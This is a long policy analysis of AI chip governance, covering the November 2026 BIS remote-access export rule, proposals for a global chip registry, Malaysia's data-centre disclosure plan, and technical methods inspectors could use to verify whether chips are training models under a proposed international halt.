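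A provider can't avoid the limit just by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings, because the rule counts capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a single whole, and a digital link is enough. The law firm suggests that providers with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest, so some may try to stay under the limit by cutting the links between sites.

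Supplying chips to even a small data center can require a license. BIS now says that its 2023 rule on supplying chips "for" a Chinese company has always applied when such a company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing capacity. If a Chinese company had rented 60 of the 100 H100s in a building, the supplier would have needed a license for them, although 60 H100s total far less than 12 million TPP. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and lawyers also question whether BIS can regulate rentals without a new law.

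The rule does not apply to data centers inside the United States, though American companies get no exemption for those they run abroad. A chip in Virginia has not been exported, so a Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s there without triggering this license requirement. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on such customers.

### When a data center takes on a new customer

Suppose a data center in Johor bought 2,000 H100s for Malaysian banks in 2025 and rents 800 of them to a Chinese company in 2027. BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs a license, even though no chip has moved. Whoever has the chips must get the license, including an operator that had no part in importing them. A supplier that ships chips without a license must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance.

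Data centers that were already renting large amounts of capacity to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS says those that continue without one may face future export restrictions. A supplier that checked only at the time of sale would miss these later changes, so the National Law Review summary of the rule advises companies to keep checking after delivery.

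### Checking the customer's customers

A company that sells chips to a foreign data center must now find out whom the data center serves. To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, the seller has to obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center doesn't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

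BIS included control as well as ownership to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. Even if a startup moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and sold most of its shares to foreign investors, the cloud provider would still have to ask who makes its decisions. Customer checks are weakest against a company that lies about who controls it.

The limit also covers computing power provided to an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or supplies models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The operator of a data center in Jakarta might know that its customer is a French software company with French owners, but to apply the rule properly, it may also need to know whom that company is building models for.

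The exception for "commercial recommender systems" also depends on use. Online shops and social networks use these systems to choose which products or posts to show, and BIS doesn't regard them as the same kind of security threat. A data center may provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP without a license if the companies use it only for such systems and the exporter files a report with BIS. Systems that include generative models do not qualify (Legal 500, *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*, 2026).

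That distinction is clear in the rule but hard to enforce, because the same chips can train a video recommender in the morning and a language model in the afternoon. If a Chinese social media company rented 5,000 H100s under the exception and misused them, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. A provider that knew only the customer's name would not notice. The exception is therefore the part of the rule that most needs a way to check how the chips are used, but BIS has so far asked mainly for a declaration.

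### Five countries and a monthly report

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Holland & Knight also lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter export rules.

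In the five countries, recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States don't need a license under this requirement. In exchange, whoever supplies or transfers the chips must report the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The required fields cover much of what a chip registry would contain:

| Information a registry needs | In the monthly report? |
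|---|---|
| Type of chip | Yes: product name, stock number and export classification |
| Performance | Yes: TPP |
| Number of chips | Yes |
| Owner | Largely: the parties to the transaction, their ultimate parents and any additional end users |
| Location | Partly: the ultimate destination at the time of the transaction |
| Date | Yes |
| Serial number of each chip | Not among the listed fields |
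| Later moves | Only if a move is itself a reportable transaction |
| Who rents the chips, and for what | No |

If an American cloud company received 4,000 B200s in Johor in March, BIS would learn by early April that the company had added 144 million TPP in Malaysia, 12 times the remote-access limit. If the company then moved half of the chips to another of its buildings there, it probably wouldn't have to report the move, because neither the user nor the use would change.

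For other recipients in the five countries, BIS gets similar information from license applications before the sale. Together, the two sets of records could show who has legally received new American AI chips along some of the main smuggling routes. With a modest change, BIS could turn these records into a partial registry by requiring serial numbers and annual confirmation that the chips are still in place. Such a registry would help a halt coalition locate clusters in Southeast Asia, but it would not include the names of the people using them.

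### What the thresholds would catch

A limit on chips becomes a limit on training only when somebody also counts the time. Chips in a real training run spend part of that time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would need 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft bans training:

750 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 2.97 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

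10²⁴ ÷ (2.97 × 10¹⁷) = 3.37 million seconds, or 39 days

On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, which make each chip two and a half times as productive, the same run takes about 16 days.

The table applies the slower speed to the draft's limit, the BIS limit and the cluster size in Biden's 2023 order.

| Threshold | H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
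| MIRI draft | 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| BIS remote-access rule | 750 | 9 hours | 39 days | 11 years |
| 2023 executive order | 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The 2023 order would have revealed only the largest clusters, those able to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The MIRI limit is much lower. A developer who stayed below it would need years to complete a forbidden run, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

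The BIS limit falls between them, and it would not prevent Chinese companies from training useful models. A company that rented 700 H100s, safely below the limit, would need 125 days for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). In a year it could perform almost nine times the computation that the MIRI draft allows for a single model. BIS measures how much capacity is available at one time, so renting for longer does not bring a customer closer to the limit. If providers obey the limit, it does prevent unlicensed use of the much larger clusters that frontier models require.

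For a halt coalition, the BIS limit also applies to the wrong companies. An American developer could train a model of any size in Malaysia without violating it, unless the developer was working for a Chinese company or supplying one with models. A Chinese company with a license could also train a model of any size there.

### What a provider can see

Cloud companies already keep billing records. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could use such information to estimate how much computing power a customer had used and to tell large-scale training from inference, without reading the customer's code or data. They wanted providers to keep records, verify customers' claims about their activities and cut off those who broke the rules.

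It is easier to establish how much computing a customer used than what the customer used it for. A customer billed for 100,000 H100-hours could have performed at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit, with the chips running at full speed throughout, so that customer did not complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run with this provider. A bill for 700,000 H100-hours would cover the 39-day run calculated above, but a company could also have spent those hours answering users' questions with a finished model.

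The pattern of chip use can help distinguish training a model from running a chatbot. In a large training run, hundreds or thousands of chips usually work in sync for weeks. They exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, save copies of the model to storage, and send little data outside the data center. Chips that serve a chatbot work in smaller groups. Requests and replies pass in and out of the data center, and demand typically drops at night.

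A customer's order gives some evidence of a training run before any work starts. Someone who asks for 700 chips in one building, connected by the fastest available network, for two months is more likely to be planning to train a model than someone who asks for the same number spread over ten cities.

These signs are less reliable than they were when Egan and Heim wrote. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and engineers train it on the results. Much of that work is inference, so it doesn't look like training. A customer that wanted to hide a run could also generate fake user traffic or vary the chips' activity, though this would slow the run somewhat. And a provider that rents out whole machines, as many do, may see only power use and network traffic.

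Nvidia already collects some of the relevant data through its Fleet Intelligence software. When foreign neoclouds have to install it, Nvidia may hold clues about training that BIS has not asked for. BIS can attach conditions to a license, so it could ask licensed data centers for similar figures if it wanted to know how Chinese customers were using their capacity.

None of this would show what a model can do, what data the customer used, or whether a run started from scratch or improved an existing model. That last distinction matters under the MIRI draft, which sets a limit ten times lower for improving an existing model. Customer checks also reveal nothing about a company that trains models on its own chips. Google, for example, is both a large cloud provider and a leading developer, and when it trains its own models there is no outside customer to identify.

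### Could a customer split a run among several providers?

A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated companies and have 2,800 in total. Each provider would see a customer below the BIS limit. If the four clusters worked together as efficiently as one, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days.

In practice they would be slower, because training chips exchange data constantly and connections between distant data centers carry much less data than the cables inside one. Researchers have developed methods that need less communication, so this protection may weaken. The linked-data-center rule might cover the arrangement if the sites effectively operate as one, but a provider can't apply it to connections it doesn't know about. Heavy traffic to another company's data center would be a warning sign.

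A better approach is to have one agency add up the orders. If every provider reported its large customers and their ultimate parent companies to that agency, the four rentals would appear together, unless the developer had used a different front company for each. Egan and Heim's scheme included reports to the government on high-risk customers. Under the November rule, customer records stay mostly with the data centers and their suppliers until BIS asks for them, and the monthly reports cover transfers of chips rather than rentals. BIS could therefore miss a split run even if all four providers followed the rule.

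### Privacy and cost

Customers have good reason to object to these checks, because a competitor can use the size and timing of a training run to work out when a new model is coming. Heim and colleagues answer that providers already hold this information for billing and need not look at the model or its data. That is a fair reply to fears about code and training data, but it doesn't settle who else may see the records. Under the November rule, a data center has to satisfy its chip supplier as well as the government, and the supplier may also sell to the data center's competitors. An independent auditor could confirm the checks without giving the supplier customers' names, if BIS were willing to accept that as sufficient.

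The cost depends on how many customers a provider must investigate. Egan and Heim wanted checks only above a high threshold, where there are few customers and each spends a lot. At an assumed price of $2.50 per H100-hour, the 39-day run would cost about $1.75 million, and a provider can afford to research a customer who spends that much. BIS set a threshold for the license but not for the ownership checks. A data center operator must identify its Chinese customers before it can add up their capacity, so even a customer with eight chips needs some screening.

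Suppliers may decide that this isn't worth the trouble, as the Nvidia sellers who reportedly cut off every provider with Chinese customers seem to have done. Such cutoffs give supporters of American dominance stricter enforcement at no cost to BIS. They are less helpful to anyone who hoped that customer checks would show what Chinese developers are training, because when customers move to Chinese cloud companies, those companies hold the records.

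## Which chips would an American export registry miss?

An American registry of exported AI chips would leave out chips that stay in the United States and chips that China makes for itself. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The registry would therefore miss most of the computing power a halt coalition has to monitor, even if every exporter reported honestly.

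### How many AI chips are there?

The best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates, which draw on company accounts, analysts' reports and customs data. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, according to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock tripled in 2025. The paper calls two- to threefold growth likely in 2026, which would bring the total to 40 to 60 million by the end of the year.

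*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the Chinese share of the AI chip stock at just over 5%. *Weekly* (chipbriefing newsletter, 2026) relays the underlying figure of 1.16 million H100-equivalents.

| What Epoch estimated | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| World stock sold | 20 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 |
| Share located in the United States | 72% of computing power sold since 2022 | October 2026 |
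| Share located in China, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% of computing power sold since 2022 | October 2026 |
| Share owned by five American companies | 71% | End of 2025 |
| Owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.16 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 |
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | End of 2025 |
| Huawei's yearly output | 880,000 H100-equivalents | Forecast for 2026 |
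| Held in undeclared data centers | Unknown | |

The two Chinese shares differ partly because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises the ownership figure to about 9%. Neither share includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

These estimates are much less exact than a registry would be. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. In most of its ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. Even a 5% error in the world total would amount to a million H100s.

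### Chips in American data centers

The biggest gap is the easiest to close, because so few companies own the chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centers are abroad, but these five companies could still report most of the chips in an American inventory.

A domestic registry couldn't rely on Nvidia's sales records alone. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them in TPUs, which it designs itself. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Besides Nvidia and AMD, a registry would now need reports from Google or Broadcom, and from Amazon, which also designs its own chips.

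Even the best-known developers' chip counts are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the power capacity OpenAI had disclosed for its data centers. For Anthropic, it could say only that the total was probably above 1 million. Both companies rent most of their chips, so a registry of owners would not list those chips under their names. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The chips stayed in the same building with the same owner, so even a registry that also tracked locations would have shown no change.

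Only the US government could make these companies report, and President Trump has revoked the 2023 order that required reports on the very largest clusters. A government that wants American developers to win has little reason to count their chips, so export enforcement is unlikely to produce a count.

### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's newest ones. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges.

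Although 4% is reassuring for someone who wants the United States to stay ahead, it is a very large number for a halt coalition. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 880,000 H100-equivalents working as one cluster would pass the draft's legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 minutes.

Outsiders can influence Huawei's output mainly through memory. Epoch thinks about 510,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Many of the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) in its best chip of 2025 reportedly came from TSMC. A registry that starts with finished chips would miss these parts. To cover them, it would need TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix to account for dies and memory too, and Taiwan and South Korea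 to check the companies' reports.

In an older forecast, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, was more optimistic about Chinese production. It calculated that SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But those dies still need memory before they can become working AI chips. Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, together delivered 1.65 million AI chips, apparently in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about twice Epoch's figure for Huawei alone, although Epoch's figure counts production rather than deliveries.

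Nobody outside China can check these figures at the factory. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Only the Chinese government can change this, by letting inspectors into the country's chip plants and data centers.

### Chips sold before reporting began

The monthly reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 cover only new transactions, so they leave out chips already in China. Some of those chips were smuggled in, but others arrived legally. Nvidia could sell weaker versions of its chips there from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024 to April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these versions made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales in those periods.

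The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, chips sold before 2027 will make up less than a fifth of the world's stock of computing power by the end of 2028. Their shrinking share helps BIS more than it helps a halt coalition, because an old H100 is less useful in a race against newer chips but can still contribute as much to a forbidden training run as it could when it was new.

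To find older chips, governments would have to start with the sales records of chip designers and server makers, ask each buyer what became of the chips, and inspect a sample. Scher and Thiergart recommended in 2024 that governments begin tracking resales of H100s right away. Customs records can also point to smuggling routes. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Investigators can use a discrepancy like this to decide where to look, but it doesn't identify the building where the servers ended up.

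Smuggled chips create a conflict between the goals of a global halt and national dominance. An owner who declares them admits to having illegal goods, so a halt coalition would probably have to offer an amnesty to get honest declarations. But BIS would be reluctant to let smugglers' customers keep the chips.

### Small clusters and gaming chips

An export record covers one sale, but a company can build a cluster from several. A company that buys eight H100s from each of three dealers has 24, a cluster that the MIRI draft would regulate but that is far below the 750 H100-equivalents in the remote-access rule. None of the dealers knows about the other purchases, so the owner would have to report the cluster. Every country with AI chips would need to require such reports.

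Export rules also exempt many weaker chips. Scher and Thiergart worry that developers might learn to combine large numbers of gaming chips for a training run. Inspectors would then have to monitor equipment that ordinary people own, which would seriously intrude on their privacy. But Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone who tried to collect that many.

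### Should inspectors follow chips or look for data centers?

A coalition could look for missing chips by searching for undeclared data centers with satellite images, electricity data and intelligence. It could also start with each factory's output, record every chip until it reaches a known data center, and use inspections or cameras to check that it stays there. Scher and Thiergart would do both, but they expect tracking chips from the factory to be more reliable against a government that is trying to cheat.

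Their main reason is that a cheating state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 linked sites of 5,000 each, and could easily afford to do so even if it made the training run cost 30% more. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. About 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts in 2023, so a government could hide the chips in a building that analysts had known about for years.

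This gets easier as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt increases about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site that needed 6 megawatts in 2024 could do the same work with about 2.3 megawatts in 2026.

A search would also find many buildings that have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data-center electricity went to other kinds of computing. Some of these buildings hold classified government networks, and a government might refuse to let inspectors in even if it was obeying the agreement. Inspectors who followed the chips could leave most of these buildings alone and concentrate on the small number of plants that make advanced chips.

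Satellite images work much better for large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses them to follow the construction of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. The analysts identified the likely AI buildings by their cooling capacity, and judged a building to be operating if streaks of color showed its cooling fans turning. As of August 2026, they put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts.

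But Horinger was built openly. Officials held a ceremony when construction began in 2023, and the analysts also relied on company disclosures. The case shows that outsiders can estimate the size of a known data center, which is easier than discovering a secret one.

Chinese chips may also be easier to find by their power use. The Horinger site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 for the H100 sites that Scher and Thiergart described. A hidden site with the computing power of 5,000 H100s would need more than 10 megawatts if it used Horinger's chips. Searching therefore works somewhat better for the chips that factory tracking is most likely to miss, at least until Huawei's chips become more efficient.

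Factory tracking fails if a plant keeps inspectors out. A plant could also report working chips as defective and sell them secretly, so inspectors would have to watch the testing and see the rejects destroyed. Factory tracking also can't locate chips that left the factory before tracking began, so inspectors would still need sales records and searches to find those.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

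Much of the missing information about exported chips is in the countries that host them. Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones out of the country. Its data centers don't have to say who uses their chips, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

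Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 12, 2026 that data centers would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) confirms the plan but describes the law as still under consideration. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

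The electricity figures would provide only a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and neither necessarily draws its full rated power. Even if they did, 7 megawatts could power 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, and the B200s would have about 1.6 times the computing power. Servers, cooling and networking add more uncertainty. But if a company had imported 10,000 H100s and its data center was drawing 1 megawatt, officials would have good reason to visit.

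Johari has offered to tell American officials which facilities hold particular chips, but he has not said whether operators must report serial numbers or accept inspections. If they report serial numbers, BIS could compare Malaysia's records with an exporter's and identify missing chips; otherwise, it could compare only totals.

Information about customers will be harder to get. In late November, the trade ministry did not yet have details of the data centers' Chinese customers. An analyst at MBSB Research said some operators provide only space, power and cooling for other companies' machines, so they may not know who uses the chips. Many also have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

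Malaysia has already shown that it will act on American decisions. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, its trade ministry arranged for data centers to be told not to host the company or six related firms, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

The plan also follows American priorities in which chips it covers. Johari said that the disclosure rule "will only apply to GPUs that are subject to US export controls". A data center in Johor would not have to declare Chinese chips that American rules did not cover. A halt coalition would need Malaysia to remove that limit and count the chips already in its data centers. It would need the same from every other country that hosts large numbers of AI chips, or developers could move to a country that didn't require disclosure.

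## How could inspectors tell what a chip is being used for?

Knowing where a chip is and who rents it doesn't show whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) therefore consider chip registries and location checks insufficient unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

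Article VII of the MIRI draft lists ways inspectors could check what chips are being used for. They could work in the building, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and use monitoring features in the chips. Operators would declare what they were running, and inspectors could re-run some of it to check. The technical body would choose the methods for each site, and it could limit the chips' speed or the links between them to make training easier to recognize.

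If inspectors can't verify what chips are being used for, the draft's fallback is to switch them off. This would let an agreement start before the verification technology is ready, but inspectors would have to keep checking that the chips stayed off. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring probably has security holes that owners could exploit, so at first every large cluster would need continuous on-site monitoring or would have to shut down. Shutting chips down is simple to verify but expensive. If governments had to shut down many chips, people would lose AI services that the agreement wasn't meant to restrict.

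### Shavit's training logs

Many later proposals build on a scheme that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023 in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Under this scheme, a running chip's built-in software occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model held in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone with the model can recompute, but that nobody can use to reconstruct the model. The developer also keeps a record of each training run, including the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model.

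Inspectors later collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask which training run each fingerprint belongs to. They re-run short stretches of that run to check that the record is genuine. A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of a hidden run.

Shavit's scheme also requires authorities to track chips from the factory. Otherwise, a developer could train on chips that no inspector knows about. A chip registry has been part of this approach from the beginning.

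### How much unexplained work is too much?

Under the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors can leave some of a data center's chip-hours unexplained, as long as those hours are too few for a forbidden run. A run at the MIRI draft's legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours at the speed the draft assumes. The table shows what that means for data centers of different sizes.

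| H100s in the data center | H100-hours in 30 days | Share that inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 720,000 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 7.2 million | 96% |
| 100,000 | 72 million | 99.6% |

A hidden run could last longer than 30 days, so the real requirement is stricter. The requirement also depends on the compute limit. If governments banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could leave more than a third of the largest data center's monthly chip-hours unexplained. The low limit in the MIRI draft gives more protection against better algorithms but requires much more precise measurement.

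*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, is the most detailed survey of possible methods. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a failure in one doesn't undermine the others. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The survey covers the use of thousands of chips for months, so its conclusions may not apply to the 16-chip clusters in the MIRI draft.

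### Inspectors inside the company

Using human inspectors requires the least new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already log the jobs employees run on their chips, so inspectors could start with existing systems. They could also question staff and use AI to search the records.

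An inspector who can read the code and talk to the engineers would learn more than any sensor could reveal. The inspector could tell why the engineers are running a job, and could therefore enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research without human direction. There are precedents for a permanent presence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world.

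AI Frontiers concedes that inspectors from a rival country would learn some of the companies' secrets, but argues that most of what the companies know already leaks through job changes, bribery and hacking. That may be true, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that wants to stay ahead, which would probably prefer to stop the leaks.

Inspectors also see only the companies and buildings they enter. To find hidden projects, AI Frontiers proposes comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites. Whole-lab inspection therefore needs a chip registry as much as the technical methods do, and no rival states have yet tried this kind of inspection.

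### Reading the power supply

Training and inference use electricity differently. During inference, when a model answers a question, a chip runs data through the model in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, and then an update to the model's weights. Memory speed is the main limit on the update, so power use dips briefly. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeat this cycle together, often about once a second.

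Four studies from 2026 tested whether an outsider could tell what a chip was being used for. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026).

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe but never showed the detector any examples of AI training. The detector learned what the declared work looked like and flagged anything different. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter on the power supply of a whole data center.

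| Study | Test | Main result | Training detected under the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy on undisguised work | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one H200 | Caught all 188 hidden training episodes | At least 99.9% of five-second readings |
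| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | Caught at least 96% of undisguised runs | 27% of five-minute readings, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought it would be difficult to identify work from power use if a determined state was trying to hide it. Disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In small-scale training, the disguise that worked best against the simulated building meter required 93% to 267% more computing power to produce an equally good model. A cheater who needs twice as many chips is also easier to find through a registry.

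But nobody has shown that the method works in a real data center full of chips. The building-level study used only synthetic data, and its meter detects a repeating cycle, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it. Kimpson used a very small model and did not test disguises that an operator had adjusted to fool this particular detector.

False alarms are another difficulty. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is very good for a single chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, as would happen in a large training run.

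Kimpson's approach also depends on recordings that contain all of the permitted work and nothing else. If inspectors forget to record something the operator is allowed to do, the monitor raises constant alarms and they notice the mistake. But an operator who slips training into the recordings can cause the monitor to miss hidden training while still appearing to work normally. Inspectors would therefore need to control the recording session closely.

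Power readings are even weaker evidence of how much work a chip has done. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same electricity use can correspond to very different amounts of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also built a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity from the meter.

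When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% at best. If that figure held for 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could use the equivalent of 590 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days. A power meter can help show that training is happening, but it can't alone provide the accounting needed for a low limit on hidden work.

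A meter does not read code, training data or users' messages, but it could still reveal something about a model. Researchers have recovered the structure of AI models from the magnetic field around a chip. Readings from a whole building would reveal much less than a probe on each chip. Probes also require physical access and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, probably continuous on-site monitoring by the authority.

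### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections that chips need to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything else.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the capacity of the cables between server racks at about 400 gigabytes per second and suggests that 100 kilobytes per second per rack would be enough for a chatbot's text. Transferring a 100-gigabyte model would take a quarter of a second at the first speed and almost 12 days at the second.

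Inspectors would check the cables and the limiting devices and would not need to see any code. The post estimates that governments could install secure limits with a year of preparation. Scher and Thiergart also considered this one of the more promising methods because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment.

Limiting the links between groups of chips fits the MIRI draft's training limit badly. On the draft's own assumptions, a group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without any outside connection. Inspectors would have to use smaller groups or combine link limits with other checks. Link limits also rely on training needing much more communication than inference. Reinforcement learning already needs less communication than older training methods, and the post concludes that the simpler limits might hardly slow it. The MIRI draft would limit research, but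 methods published before an agreement would still be available.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can also check a declaration by repeating some of the work. The operator declares which model it is running, and devices on the network record what goes into and out of the servers. Inspectors choose a few of these records at random, run the same inputs through the declared model on a separate, trusted cluster, and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

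A match shows that the declared model produced the sampled output. It doesn't show that the servers did nothing else, so inspectors must also estimate how much time or memory the declared work needed and compare this with how much was available. They could, for example, require the operator to fill unused memory with random data and return parts of it at short notice. Servers that can do this have little memory left for a hidden model.

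Precision is again the problem, because chips don't always produce exactly the same output from the same input, so inspectors must tolerate small differences. According to the LessWrong post, existing prototypes leave about 1% of the output unexplained. Its author wanted less than 0.01% to be confident of stopping hidden training by this method alone, and knew of no prototype that met this or the post's other targets. In a later edit, the author was more hopeful and expected prototypes of some of the methods within months.

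Re-running work exposes more information than metering power does, because the trusted cluster needs the model and samples of what users sent to the model. Scher and Thiergart call a data center that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both countries physically guard, so that neither can copy the contents. They list building such clusters and testing for code designed to deceive the inspectors among the unsolved problems.

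### Logs signed by the chip

A chip could instead keep the evidence itself, as in Shavit's scheme. It would record which program it had run, produce fingerprints of the model and sign the log with its secret key. Inspectors could check the signature without reading the model. Recent chips already have some of the necessary features. They can block unapproved software at startup and run programs in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read.

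Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. It could also provide evidence remotely, with fewer visits. But the owner holds the chip and may have years to attack it. If the owner extracts the key, it can sign false logs as easily as false locations. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent technical checks, both on and off the chip, until researchers make substantial progress, and insecure chips might need replacing.

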